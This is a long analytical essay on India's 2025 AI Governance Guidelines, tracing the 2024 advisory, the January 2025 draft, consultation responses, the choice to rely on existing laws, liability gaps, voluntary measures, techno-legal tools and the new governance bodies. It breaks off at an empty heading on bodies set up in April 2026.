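# India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines and the decision against a new AI law

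## Indian law before the Guidelines, and the January 2025 draft report

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* are a non-binding policy document that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published on 5 November 2025. An expert committee concluded in the Guidelines that existing laws could deal with many AI risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". The government reopened the question in 2026. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that October that the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper he had promised within a month was still late on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

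### Acts, rules, advisories and guidelines

Whether India needed a new AI law depended on what existing laws could do and which instruments the government could use without going back to Parliament. An Act of Parliament can create duties, offences and penalties. A ministry can make binding rules under an Act, but only within the powers the Act gives it. It can also issue an advisory telling companies what it expects. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes, though they do show what policy the government favours. A guideline is only a recommendation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) says that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than legislation, but that an organisation faces no penalty for ignoring it.

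Three Acts matter most here. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) is India's main law on online services and computer crime. It criminalises identity theft and cheating by impersonation online, and lets the government order the blocking of online content.

Section 79 of the same Act protects intermediaries, the services that receive, store or transmit data for other people, from liability for what those people post. To qualify, a service broadly must not select or modify the content and must exercise due diligence, as set out in MeitY's binding 2021 rules (the IT Rules). A web host easily meets the first condition, but a chatbot that composes its own answers may not, and this question was still unsettled when the government began to work on AI policy.

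The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) governs personal data in digital form. An organisation generally needs a person's consent, or one of a list of permitted purposes, to process such data, and people can ask for their data to be corrected or erased. Parliament had passed the Act before the January 2025 draft report, but it was not yet in force, so it did not yet provide a safeguard against AI. The criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the colonial-era penal code in July 2024. Its provisions on cheating, forgery and defamation do not mention AI, but they cover offences committed with it. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice to steal money is committing the offence of cheating.

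### The March 2024 advisory

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". But around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, the proposed replacement for the IT Act, and the blueprint included the regulation of "high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

MeitY changed course abruptly on 1 March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to Indian users (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024). National elections were approaching, and Google's Gemini chatbot had just given a controversial answer to a journalist's question about the prime minister. According to Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), MeitY also wanted labels on fallible systems,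 a pop-up warning users that output might be wrong, and metadata to help investigators trace AI-generated content.

The advisory looked like a licensing system, which an advisory cannot create. But MeitY presented it as guidance on due diligence under the IT Rules, and platforms must exercise due diligence to keep their immunity under section 79. A platform that ignored the advisory therefore risked a court fight over whether it was still immune.

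Start-up founders objected to the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. On 15 March, MeitY replaced it with a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked for disclaimers about unreliable output, as Inc42 reported in *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*.

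Nachiappan takes the reversal as a sign of agility, but there is a less flattering account. An unnamed official told Carnegie India (2024), the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre, that the first advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. This is only one official's word, but it fits other evidence of a divided government. A member of the prime minister's economic council had argued for "proactive regulatory intervention", while a second official complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI risk. If the account is right, the two weeks in March are better evidence of how easily the government can impose and withdraw a requirement with no statute behind it than of how quickly India corrects its mistakes.

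### What the subcommittee proposed in January 2025

Before the advisory, the government had already set up an advisory group to develop a regulatory framework for AI suited to India. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, chaired the group, which included members from several ministries. On 9 November 2023 MeitY formed a drafting subcommittee under the group. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the subcommittee, according to Hindustan Times (2025). MeitY published the subcommittee's "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" (the January report) on 6 January 2025.

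The subcommittee declined to define AI, on the ground that any fixed definition would age badly. It set out eight principles, which Rishikaa and Singh (2025) summarise in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*:

- transparency
- accountability
- safety, reliability and robustness
- privacy and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human-centred values and "do no harm"
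- inclusive and sustainable innovation
- digital-by-design governance

Most of these would be familiar to anyone who has read the AI principles of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, on which the subcommittee drew. The last is different in kind. It commits the government to using technology itself to regulate AI and check compliance, an idea that Indian officials call the techno-legal approach. The subcommittee suggested, for instance, that each participant in the making and spreading of AI content could carry a unique, unchangeable identifier, and that watermarks could follow the content throughout its life. (In its conclusion the subcommittee wrote of "seven principles", not eight, perhaps because it thought of this one as a method.)

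The draft report also proposed that regulators look at a system's whole life, from development through deployment to "diffusion", and at everyone involved: the people whose data a developer uses, the data providers, the developers, the deployers and the end users. A regulator who looks only at the developer will miss harms that begin when a hospital or a bank uses the model in a way its developer never tested.

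The central part of the report was a gap analysis, in which the subcommittee compared existing law with particular harms. It found the law sufficient for deepfakes, because the IT Act and the criminal code already cover people who make and distribute malicious fakes. However, the authorities lack a technical means of finding the material before it does serious damage. The subcommittee reached a similar view on cybersecurity. The rules of CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, and those for critical infrastructure already cover AI systems, though regulators need to apply them more firmly.

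Copyright was different because the problem was the wording of the statute. Indian law has a closed list of uses that need no permission, and the subcommittee read the research exception as "extremely narrow", covering neither commercial research nor research by non-profit institutions. On that reading, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books without a licence is probably infringing. The subcommittee proposed no amendment, but asked the public what safeguards rights holders needed and how much human effort should make someone the author of a work that a model generated. It left open whether current laws were adequate to deal with bias.

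The subcommittee also observed that providers and deployers of AI systems cannot claim immunity under section 79 by default, because in many situations they "select or modify the content". Hindustan Times noted that this was an observation, not a recommendation. It was still significant because it meant that the main liability rule of the Indian internet might not cover the makers of generative AI at all.

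The subcommittee then made six recommendations:

1. The government should create a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee to bring ministries and regulators together, with outside experts among its members. The Principal Scientific Adviser could chair it.
2. MeitY should house a Technical Secretariat to advise that committee, map the Indian AI industry and spot gaps in regulation. Ministry officials, outside hires and consultants would staff it.
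3. The secretariat should run a database of AI incidents, covering malfunctions, discriminatory outcomes, privacy violations and physical safety problems. At first only public bodies would have to report, while the secretariat would encourage private firms to do so. The stated aim was "harm mitigation, not fault finding".
4. The secretariat should seek voluntary commitments from industry, such as regular transparency reports, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and review by outside experts, with baseline commitments for highly capable or widely used systems.
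5. It should study whether watermarking, labelling and similar measures actually work against AI risks.
6. A sub-group should work with MeitY on what to put into the proposed Digital India Act.

None of this would have created a regulator with its own powers, and the subcommittee advised against giving either new body a statutory basis for the time being. Storyboard18 quotes its reasoning: "Regulation imposes costs on everyone", so the risk of harm "has to be real and specific" before regulation is worth discussing. The subcommittee also counted lost innovation as a harm, since unclear law can stop people from building things. The incident database fits this reasoning, because if regulation must wait for evidence of harm, somebody has to collect that evidence. But private companies may ignore the database, and they have the most to lose from reporting their own failures, so it is a poor way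 to collect the evidence.

*India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, a Tech Policy Press analysis, found it unclear whether the subcommittee favoured a new statute. According to the analysis, the subcommittee's emphasis on minimising harm brought it closer to the European Union, which has a comprehensive AI Act, than to the United Kingdom. The sixth recommendation left a little room for a statute, but the Digital India Act had barely moved since the public meetings of 2023. In January 2025, the month the subcommittee's report came out, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that the ministry was in no hurry with the Act and that existing laws were sufficient for now.

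### The consultation and three responses

MeitY at first allowed comments only until 27 January 2025. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital rights group, called the 20-day window far too short, and MeitY extended the deadline to 27 February after pressure from the foundation and other organisations. The foundation still objected that the online comment form and English-language documents shut out many of the people on whom officials might use AI.

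Accounts of the size of the response differ. The usual figure is more than 2,500 submissions, but on 19 March, three weeks after the deadline, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that MeitY had received "more than 100 suggestions", as Nagar (2025) reported in *Public consultation on 'AI Governance Guidelines Development' completed*. One guess is that the smaller figure covers distinct proposals and the larger one covers every form received. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked MeitY to publish all the submissions and let people comment on one another's, which would have explained the difference. Several organisations posted their own comments online.

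The foundation's main demand was enforceable law. It argued that principles such as fairness have circulated since 2018 and remain aspirations unless somebody can enforce them. It asked for legislation requiring outside audits and algorithmic impact assessments, with stricter treatment for high-risk uses such as policing and welfare than for a simple chatbot. It considered existing statutes inadequate because their drafters had human decision-makers in mind. One of its examples was gig work, where an algorithm assigns jobs and sets pay, and workers rarely get to see how.

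The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, started from nearly the opposite premise. It told MeitY that "AI" is a marketing term for machine learning, which has been filtering spam and translating text for some 30 years, and that most worries about it are old worries about computers. It argued that governing AI would therefore mean governing all digital technology, and free expression with it. The group expected contracts between developers and their customers to settle many questions of liability. It thought regulation should depend on the damage a product can do, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Medical diagnosis software, for example, might deserve the same scrutiny as prescription drugs, and navigation software the same scrutiny as other aircraft technology.

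These two positions differ on whether a person harmed by an AI system could win a case under existing law. The Internet Governance Project looks right about impersonation scams, since the crime is the same whatever the tool. Discrimination is harder. The group observed that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so anyone who can prove that an application discriminates can challenge it. But victims tend to lack that proof. The Internet Freedom Foundation warned of "proxy discrimination", in which a system never sees a person's caste or religion but relies on other data that track it closely, as a surname or an address might. An applicant rejected by a private lender's model has no obvious way to find out that this happened. Constitutional guarantees of equality also traditionally bind public bodies, as the foundation acknowledged, although it argued that the Supreme Court has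 extended some duties to powerful private ones. The case for relying on existing law therefore looks weak for discrimination, and the subcommittee had left the question open.

The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, mainly questioned whether the state could carry out the subcommittee's proposals. It wanted the government to map central and state rules and check what existing regulators could manage before turning to technical enforcement. It pointed to a blockchain-based land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that, according to research it cited, had weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. It criticised the incident database for recording harm only after it occurred, when officials could instead assess risks before deploying a system. It also noted that the public bodies required to report incidents often buy their AI and may not understand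 it well enough to explain what went wrong. It feared that companies would capture a secretariat staffed from industry, and proposed a cap on industry members.

The Centre also favoured audits and had some evidence that they were practicable. In its own survey, 77 percent of healthcare institutions and 64 percent of technology companies already audited or evaluated the privacy and security of their data. AI developers would welcome its position on copyright, however. It called the presumption that training on copyrighted works amounts to infringement "premature and unfounded", arguing that training makes non-expressive use of a work, meaning that it does not present the work for a reader or viewer to enjoy. It added that the fair-dealing clause in the Copyright Act's list of exceptions, which covers private or personal use, including research, is more open-ended than the other clauses in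 the same section.

All three groups doubted the techno-legal approach. The Internet Governance Project did not believe that watermarks and labels could solve problems such as bias, while the other two worried about people with little or no internet access. Law students and their professor at the Cell for Law and Technology, NLIU Bhopal, also objected in their *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the subcommittee had contemplated tracing "unlawful information" at the government's request without defining the term. They argued that users therefore could not know in advance what might make them liable.

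Pressure also came from the other side. Writing in the newspaper Mint, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan found the recommendations largely uncontroversial but the reasoning behind them harmful to Indian industry. Matthan (2025) argued that the subcommittee had relied too heavily on principles from the Global North, where countries are more developed and so weigh risk and reward differently. Six months later he was on the committee that MeitY formed to revise the draft.

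## The November 2025 Guidelines and the case for relying on existing laws

### The drafting committee and the seven sutras

In July 2025 MeitY formed a drafting committee to review the comments on the January report and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and five of its eleven members were officials from MeitY, its IndiaAI Mission or the telecoms department. The others included Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, both fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, Sharad Sharma of the software industry group iSPIRT, and Matthan. Annexure 1 of the Guidelines lists another member, Kalika Bali, as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the launch announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists Bali as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. The annexure should have included that affiliation, since Microsoft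 sells the kind of systems under discussion. No member came from a digital rights, consumer or labour group.

Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had also worked on the January report, yet the new text was very different. The emphasis moved from minimising risk to promoting innovation with guardrails, according to LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), and the committee dropped much of the OECD and NITI Aayog material behind the earlier draft. (One piece of the OECD's work survived. The January subcommittee had refused to define AI, but the new glossary contains a definition that is almost word for word the OECD's.)

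Matthan had criticized the January report for relying on principles from richer countries. Matthan (2025) reports in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that this time the drafting committee unanimously chose seven principles from an August 2025 report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. He had also sat on the Reserve Bank's committee, which wrote the principles for the financial sector. The drafting committee adapted them for the whole economy and calls them sutras: Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.

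The third sutra caused the most argument. In full, it reads, "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read literally, this means a regulator should allow an AI tool if its likely benefits and harms are equal. If there is good evidence of serious harm, other things are not equal and the sutra does not apply.

But regulators seldom know enough to tell whether the arguments for innovation and restraint are evenly balanced. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* that the sutra in effect creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever a regulator is uncertain. That reading is plausible because the committee advised regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary".

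### The argument against a new law

The committee wanted regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The Reserve Bank would oversee a bank's lending model, and the securities regulator would oversee a trading algorithm, because each already has powers in its field and knows how firms there behave.

The committee found that "many of the risks" from AI fall under current statutes, such as those on computer crime, data protection and consumer protection. It added that these laws work only if regulators enforce them promptly and consistently. To help with this, it proposed a master circular for companies, a single document listing the existing rules that apply to AI.

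Where existing law falls short, the committee preferred to amend the particular statute. For example, Indian law bans tests to find out the sex of a foetus, because some parents use the result to abort girls. An AI model that reads radiology images could also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the Act containing the ban with such models in mind. A general AI law would be a less direct way to fix such a specific problem.

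For emerging risks, the committee wanted companies to start with voluntary measures. These would cost less than regulation while the industry was young and show which safeguards work. Regulators could later make some of them compulsory.

The conclusion is conditional. The Guidelines, as MeitY published them, call a separate law unnecessary "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". The committee also wrote that autonomous AI agents "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance", and its long-term plans include new laws for emerging risks.

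Officials held the same position for the rest of the year. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said at the launch that the government had no immediate plans for a law but would act swiftly if the need became urgent. On 16 December he said that the government wanted to avoid new AI laws unless "absolutely necessary", adding that "as it is, we are a country with many laws", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

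Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave the government's position to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. The Press Information Bureau's release, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), repeats that India does not need a new "horizontal" law, covering AI in every sector, "at this stage". It confirms that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The headline's claim holds only where some other law or regulator already restricts the system, because the Guidelines are not binding and cannot themselves prohibit deployment.

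### A rejected job applicant

Annexure 4 of the Guidelines matches seven kinds of AI harm with the statutes that might apply. Some of the matches are convincing. For example, a company that runs misleading advertisements about its AI service breaks consumer law just as it would by lying about any other product. Other matches were weaker at the time. For the use of personal data in training without consent, the committee relied partly on the DPDP Act, which was not yet in force.

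The entry on hiring is the hardest test of relying on existing laws. The committee lists four laws for "discrimination in hiring decisions" but does not say which of their sections would help a qualified applicant whom a private company's AI tool rejected after scoring their CV and recorded interview.

A first example is an applicant with a stammer whom the tool marks down for halting speech. India Code's *The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016* (2016) defines discrimination by its "purpose or effect", so the applicant need not prove that anyone meant to exclude disabled people. Section 3(3) bans such discrimination unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", and a call centre might say that its work requires fluent speech. The Act's specific ban on discrimination in employment binds only a "Government establishment", according to Indian Kanoon's *Section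 20(1) in The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016* (2016), so a private employer can also argue that Parliament deliberately left private hiring out. The applicant must then rely on the general ban in section 3(3).

The law on transgender people is clearer about private employers. Section 9 forbids any establishment, including a company, to discriminate against a transgender person in recruitment. But the applicant must meet the statutory definition, which Parliament narrowed from 25 May 2026. According to India Code's *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019* (2019), the definition now covers people with certain socio-cultural identities, such as hijra, people with intersex variations, and people forced by others to take on a transgender identity. It excludes people with "self-perceived sexual identities", so a trans woman outside the listed groups can no longer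 use the Act. Even an applicant who qualifies may have little remedy. Every establishment must appoint a complaints officer, but the criminal penalties cover matters such as forced labour, eviction and abuse. They do not list refusal to hire, although a lawyer might try to argue that it is "economic abuse".

The Code on Wages, 2019 bars employers from discriminating on the basis of sex when they recruit for the same or similar work. A woman would have to show that the hiring tool treated her worse than men who applied for the same kind of job, but the employer holds the data that would show this.

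The fourth law, the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989, protects Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, and members of listed tribal communities. It is a criminal statute that punishes specific abuses by people outside those groups, not a general equal-opportunity law. A prosecutor would have to fit the rejection into one of the listed offences and prove the case against an identifiable offender. That would be very difficult if the rejection resulted from proxy discrimination, which the Internet Freedom Foundation had warned about, and nobody at the company had noticed the pattern.

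None of the four laws gives applicants a claim for discrimination based on religion, age, home region or sexual orientation. A Muslim applicant whom the tool rejects because of their name, for example, has no claim for religious discrimination. Applicants whom the laws do protect still have to find out what happened, because none of the four requires the company to disclose that software scored them or to explain the score.

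The committee was therefore right that existing statutes reach many harms, but for hiring it listed statutes without identifying a remedy. It called for an urgent review of gaps in the law, but it chose liability, data protection, content authentication and copyright for detailed discussion and left out discrimination.

### A family cut off from food rations

None of the seven entries in Annexure 4 specifically covers decisions that the government makes with AI. That matters in cases like one from the southern state of Telangana, which used a computer system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who qualified for subsidised food. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026), citing reporting by Al Jazeera, describes how a widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car. Officials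 accepted the system's answer. Thousands of families lost benefits, and to get them back they had to prove they were poor enough to qualify.

Pattanaik argues that no law required an official to explain the decision or review it. That may go slightly too far, since the Constitution binds public bodies and a family can in principle take the state to court. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for people who have just lost their food. The widow needed a warning before the rations stopped, a reason, and someone with the power to correct a mistaken identity.

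The committee did recommend several measures that would have helped, including that organisations deploying AI offer complaint channels in several languages and that humans be able to override a system's output at critical points. But it set no special duties for the state, although the Internet Freedom Foundation had asked for government uses to be held to the strictest standards. The Foundation pointed out that the Guidelines include no public register of the algorithms used in welfare or policing and no right to a human alternative for essential services. Reliance on sectoral regulators is also least convincing for government uses, because the committee named no body that could discipline a state food department as the Reserve Bank can discipline a lender.

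### Who is liable when a system causes harm

The committee was most candid about gaps in the IT Act, which is more than two decades old. The Act defines an intermediary broadly enough to include telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafes, but it is unclear how the definition applies to systems that generate content. Like the January subcommittee, the drafting committee thought that the section 79 immunity probably does not cover many such systems. It went further and recommended amending the Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and what obligations their makers have.

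A second uncertainty is how to divide responsibility among the companies involved. In the hiring example, one firm may have built the underlying model, another may have turned it into a recruitment product, and the employer may have set the pass mark. Each can blame the others, and the applicant has dealt only with the employer.

The committee proposed graded liability, under which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. A vendor that tested its recruitment tool for bias and warned customers about the results would bear less responsibility than one that tested nothing, while an employer that ignored the warning would bear more. This is a sensible way to divide blame, but the committee did not specify the grades, who would set them or who would have to prove a lack of care.

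The Guidelines also leave open who would pay when AI causes harm "despite reasonable precautions", a possibility the committee accepted. The committee noted the Reserve Bank committee's call for tolerance of first-time errors in finance, but a regulator's leniency need not prevent a victim from suing. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, complained that the committee proposed graded penalties while also warning against stifling innovation. In an explainer of February 2026, MeitY conceded that there was "insufficient clarity" about liability among developers, deployers and users, and that users often lack an effective way to complain.

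### What voluntary measures ask of companies

Until the law changes, much depends on what companies agree to do. In an April 2025 paper on self-regulation, which the committee cited, Mohanty argued that a scheme counts as self-regulation only if firms are free to join, it creates no binding duties, and a firm that breaks its commitments faces damage to its reputation but no legal action. He also called civil society's participation crucial to a scheme's credibility.

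The committee's first example is the *Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*, from the software trade association NASSCOM. It belongs to the loosest category in the Guidelines, non-binding principles for safe and ethical AI that a company adopts for itself. Other categories are more demanding. Technical standards give firms specific criteria to measure, as in the telecom engineering centre's standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. Firms that sign collective pledges usually have to disclose how they have honoured them. Companies that undergo audits have the system itself checked, sometimes by an outsider, and disclose the result.

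The committee also expected anyone who develops or deploys AI in India to obey the law, create a complaints procedure and publish transparency reports on the risks to people in India. If a report contains trade secrets, the company can give it to the regulator in confidence. Low-risk products might need little more than these measures, while those in health or finance might need extra safeguards.

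In return the committee suggested four incentives:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can try out a product under supervision and with some legal immunity, provided it publishes what it tested and what went wrong
- public recognition, such as a government certificate or rating
- toolkits and technical help to make compliance cheaper
- venture capital for firms that take a responsible approach

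These incentives might well attract a start-up that wants a government endorsement to show its customers. They offer much less to a large foreign company with money and a reputation, and they would not deter a careless firm. The committee wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" to ensure compliance within 9 to 12 months. The Internet Freedom Foundation took this to mean that MeitY would consider binding rules if voluntary measures had failed by then, but the wording does not commit MeitY to doing so.

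### Critics and replies

The committee's supporters based their case mainly on India's stage of development. Ravindran said the committee avoided the word "regulation" so that people would not see the document as something that "throttles AI adoption in India". Mohanty told Murali Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, that self-regulation gives developers more freedom than the EU's binding rules while still managing risk. Matthan welcomed the "pro-innovation tilt", but stressed that the text contained the committee's recommendations and that it was up to the government to act on them.

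Yash Shah, a software executive, told Murali Krishnan that a financial start-up in Bengaluru can deploy an AI model for assessing borrowers sooner under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory ones. This is probably true, and faster deployment could benefit borrowers whom banks have ignored, but it would not make discrimination easier to prove.

The committee discussed the effects of recommendation engines on children's mental development and listed market concentration among the systemic risks, though it did little about market concentration. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, was therefore too sweeping when she told Murali Krishnan that the Guidelines were silent on psychological harm and did not discuss market concentration. She was more justified in saying that the committee had not explained how India would meet its aims, such as better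 access to public data when the quality of those data remains poor. The lawyer Pawan Duggal made the simplest objection, that nothing happens to a company that disregards the Guidelines. Mohanty would presumably agree, since he regards the absence of legal penalties as part of what makes a measure voluntary.

The dispute is therefore about whether companies behave well without the threat of a penalty. The most useful evidence is a 2024 MIT Technology Review assessment, cited in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (Malhotra, 2025), of the voluntary pledges that AI companies had made to the White House. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but little on consumer protection or the use of personal data without consent. This is one review of one set of pledges, but it suggests that firms are more likely to keep promises that suit their engineers than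 promises that protect people outside the company.

Malhotra argued that voluntary commitments can work, but only under certain conditions. One is a competitive market, in which customers can leave a company that behaves badly. India's competition authority has found that a few large firms dominate several levels of the country's AI industry. Malhotra also wanted independent audits and clear remedies for people who are harmed, and objected that the committee had left complaints procedures to the companies' discretion. The committee's text is ambiguous about whether these procedures would be voluntary. Its list of recommendations uses the word "mandate" for them, but the government would need a law or binding rules to make them mandatory.

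Indian commentators also disagreed about what the Guidelines were for. Sinha thought they achieved little beyond giving the government a framework to present at the international AI summit it was hosting in February 2026. The Law School Policy Review (2026) described a "third way" that governs AI through soft law and avoids premature regulation. Mint's editorial *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) treated the Guidelines as a trial whose results would show whether India needed a dedicated bill. Those results would depend partly on the incident database. The committee kept reporting to it voluntary for companies, as in the January report, and promised confidentiality without threatening penalties. Malhotra wanted reporting to be mandatory and the reports to be public.

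## Techno-legal tools, the AI Safety Institute and the new governance bodies

With no new law and mostly voluntary duties, the drafting committee needed other ways to influence how companies behave. It proposed building some legal rules into the technology itself and having public bodies test AI systems and coordinate the regulators.

### Rules that enforce themselves

Under the techno-legal approach to data and AI, engineers write a legal requirement into a technical standard or protocol, and the system then permits only what the rule allows. A speed limiter in a lorry similarly enforces a speed limit without a police officer. The Guidelines published by MeitY say that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". The approach suits India because the state already runs digital services on a huge scale, such as Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the instant payment system.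 A rule built into one of these reaches everyone who uses it.

The committee had fairly modest expectations of techno-legal tools. It recommended them where the law already has a clear objective, such as data protection, and where many people would benefit. It intended them to support laws and voluntary measures rather than replace them.

The committee observed that a human supervisor cannot keep up with a high-speed trading algorithm, so an automatic circuit breaker may be a better safeguard. Techno-legal tools suit this case especially well because a programmer can express the rule as a number, the price movement at which trading must stop. Many other legal rules require judgment. For example, no protocol can settle whether a call centre's demand for fluent speech is proportionate under the disability law.

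### One borrower's data under DEPA

The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data with permission, first used in finance. It relies on consent tokens, digital records of what a person has agreed to share. The committee discussed adapting DEPA to the training of AI models but did not set out the steps.

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model that assesses borrowers, and a woman in Pune has five years of records at her bank. A system of this kind could handle her data as follows:

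1. The start-up requests particular records for a stated purpose, and she approves the request. The token records what she agreed to share, with whom, why and for how long. This step enforces the DPDP Act's requirement of consent for a specified purpose.
2. The bank's software checks the token and releases only the records it covers. This enforces the rule that consent extends only to data necessary for the purpose.
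3. The records go to a closed computing environment, where the start-up's training program runs without its staff seeing her statements. This helps to meet the duty to keep personal data secure.
4. Privacy software removes identifying details or adds statistical noise, which makes it harder for anyone to extract her salary from the finished model. This serves the same duty.
5. The system logs every use, so that an auditor can compare the log with the tokens. If she withdraws her consent, the software refuses any further request, which enforces her right to withdraw.

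A paper consent form could contain most of the same promises. But with the token, the bank's software rejects an invalid request immediately, so she does not have to discover a breach and then prove it.

The protection weakens once training is over. If she withdraws her consent a year later, the bank can stop sending records, but the model has already learned from the old ones. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, and the IndiaAI Mission supports some of this work.

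The committee also acknowledged that privacy tools can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, because the noise that hides one person's salary also blurs the patterns the model is meant to find. It said DEPA has only "a limited role" in governing what a model does after training. The start-up's model could reject good borrowers from poor districts even though every token was valid. The committee therefore wanted bias audits, transparency requirements and sector-specific rules alongside DEPA.

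A deeper problem is that engineers cannot build a legal duty into software until lawmakers have decided what it is, and elsewhere in the Guidelines the committee listed questions that are still open. It was unsure whether purpose limitation, the rule that step 1 enforces, is compatible with how modern AI systems work. It also wanted more clarity on the exemptions for training on publicly available personal data. If an exemption covers the woman's public social media posts, a developer can train on them without any token.

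Software can also enforce a mistake, as the widow in Telangana found. DEPA would check whether someone had permission to use a record, but not whether the record is correct. Consent is also a weak safeguard here, because a person who badly needs a loan will probably approve whatever the lender asks for.

### Watermarks and provenance records

The committee's second major use for the techno-legal approach was content authentication, or determining whether an AI system made or altered a piece of content. A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image, recording or text that detection software can find. A provenance record is a history of how a file was made and edited. Under the industry standard C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a camera or editing program can attach a digitally signed provenance record to a file. The signature no longer matches if anyone later tampers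 with the file.

Both methods can fail. A screenshot of a signed photograph is a new file without the history, and a website may strip the record when a user uploads the original. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but cropping, heavy compression or another AI model may damage it, and paraphrasing can remove one from text. A fraudster can also run a downloadable model with watermarking switched off. A video without a mark may therefore still be fake.

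The committee acknowledged that malicious actors can bypass these safeguards and that tracing content creates privacy risks. For example, a record linking a video of police violence to a particular phone could expose the person who filmed it.

It recommended that an expert committee develop global standards and test them rigorously, "with a focus on certifying information as genuine". This is more promising than relying on labels for fakes, because a news agency wants people to recognise its photographs, while a fraudster does not want to label a forgery. However, viewers may start to distrust genuine footage from people whose phones cannot sign it. In early 2026, without waiting for global standards, the government made labelling synthetic content a legal duty.

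### An institute without enforcement powers

The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI) in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The committee wanted the institute to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India, and suggested a hub-and-spoke model in which a central secretariat coordinates work by universities, companies and other partners.

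Under the committee's plan, the AISI would test AI systems, study emerging risks, draft standards and testing methods, and train officials. It would also offer companies tools for reducing bias and explaining a model's output, and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee named the AISI as a possible author of the master circular on existing law, although it is a technical institute.

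None of these functions includes the power to demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer. Enforcement stays with the sector regulators. The AISI is also supposed to report on "industry compliance" to the new governance bodies, but it would depend on companies or regulators for much of the information.

A testing body can have influence without legal powers. If the AISI showed that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Tamil but not in English, the developer would have a strong reason to fix it and the health authorities would have evidence to act on. But the results would have to become known, and the committee did not ask the AISI to publish its tests.

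### Who was meant to do what

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group (AIGG) to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it. MeitY would remain the lead ministry, and each sector regulator would monitor harms and enforce the rules in its own field.

If a phone company used AI to detect scam calls and wrongly cut off a small clinic, the AI Safety Institute could design a test of how often such systems make this mistake, and the government's telecom engineering centre could turn the test into a standard. The telecom regulator would decide whether companies had to meet it. If that regulator and the data protection authorities gave companies conflicting instructions, the AI Governance Group would try to settle the matter, with advice from the Technology and Policy Expert Committee.

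This arrangement depends on each field having a capable regulator. The committee's illustrative table of ministries and regulators lists bodies for finance, insurance, telecoms, health, education and agriculture, but not the labour ministry, which again leaves the rejected job applicant with no obvious authority to turn to.

### The bodies set up in April 2026

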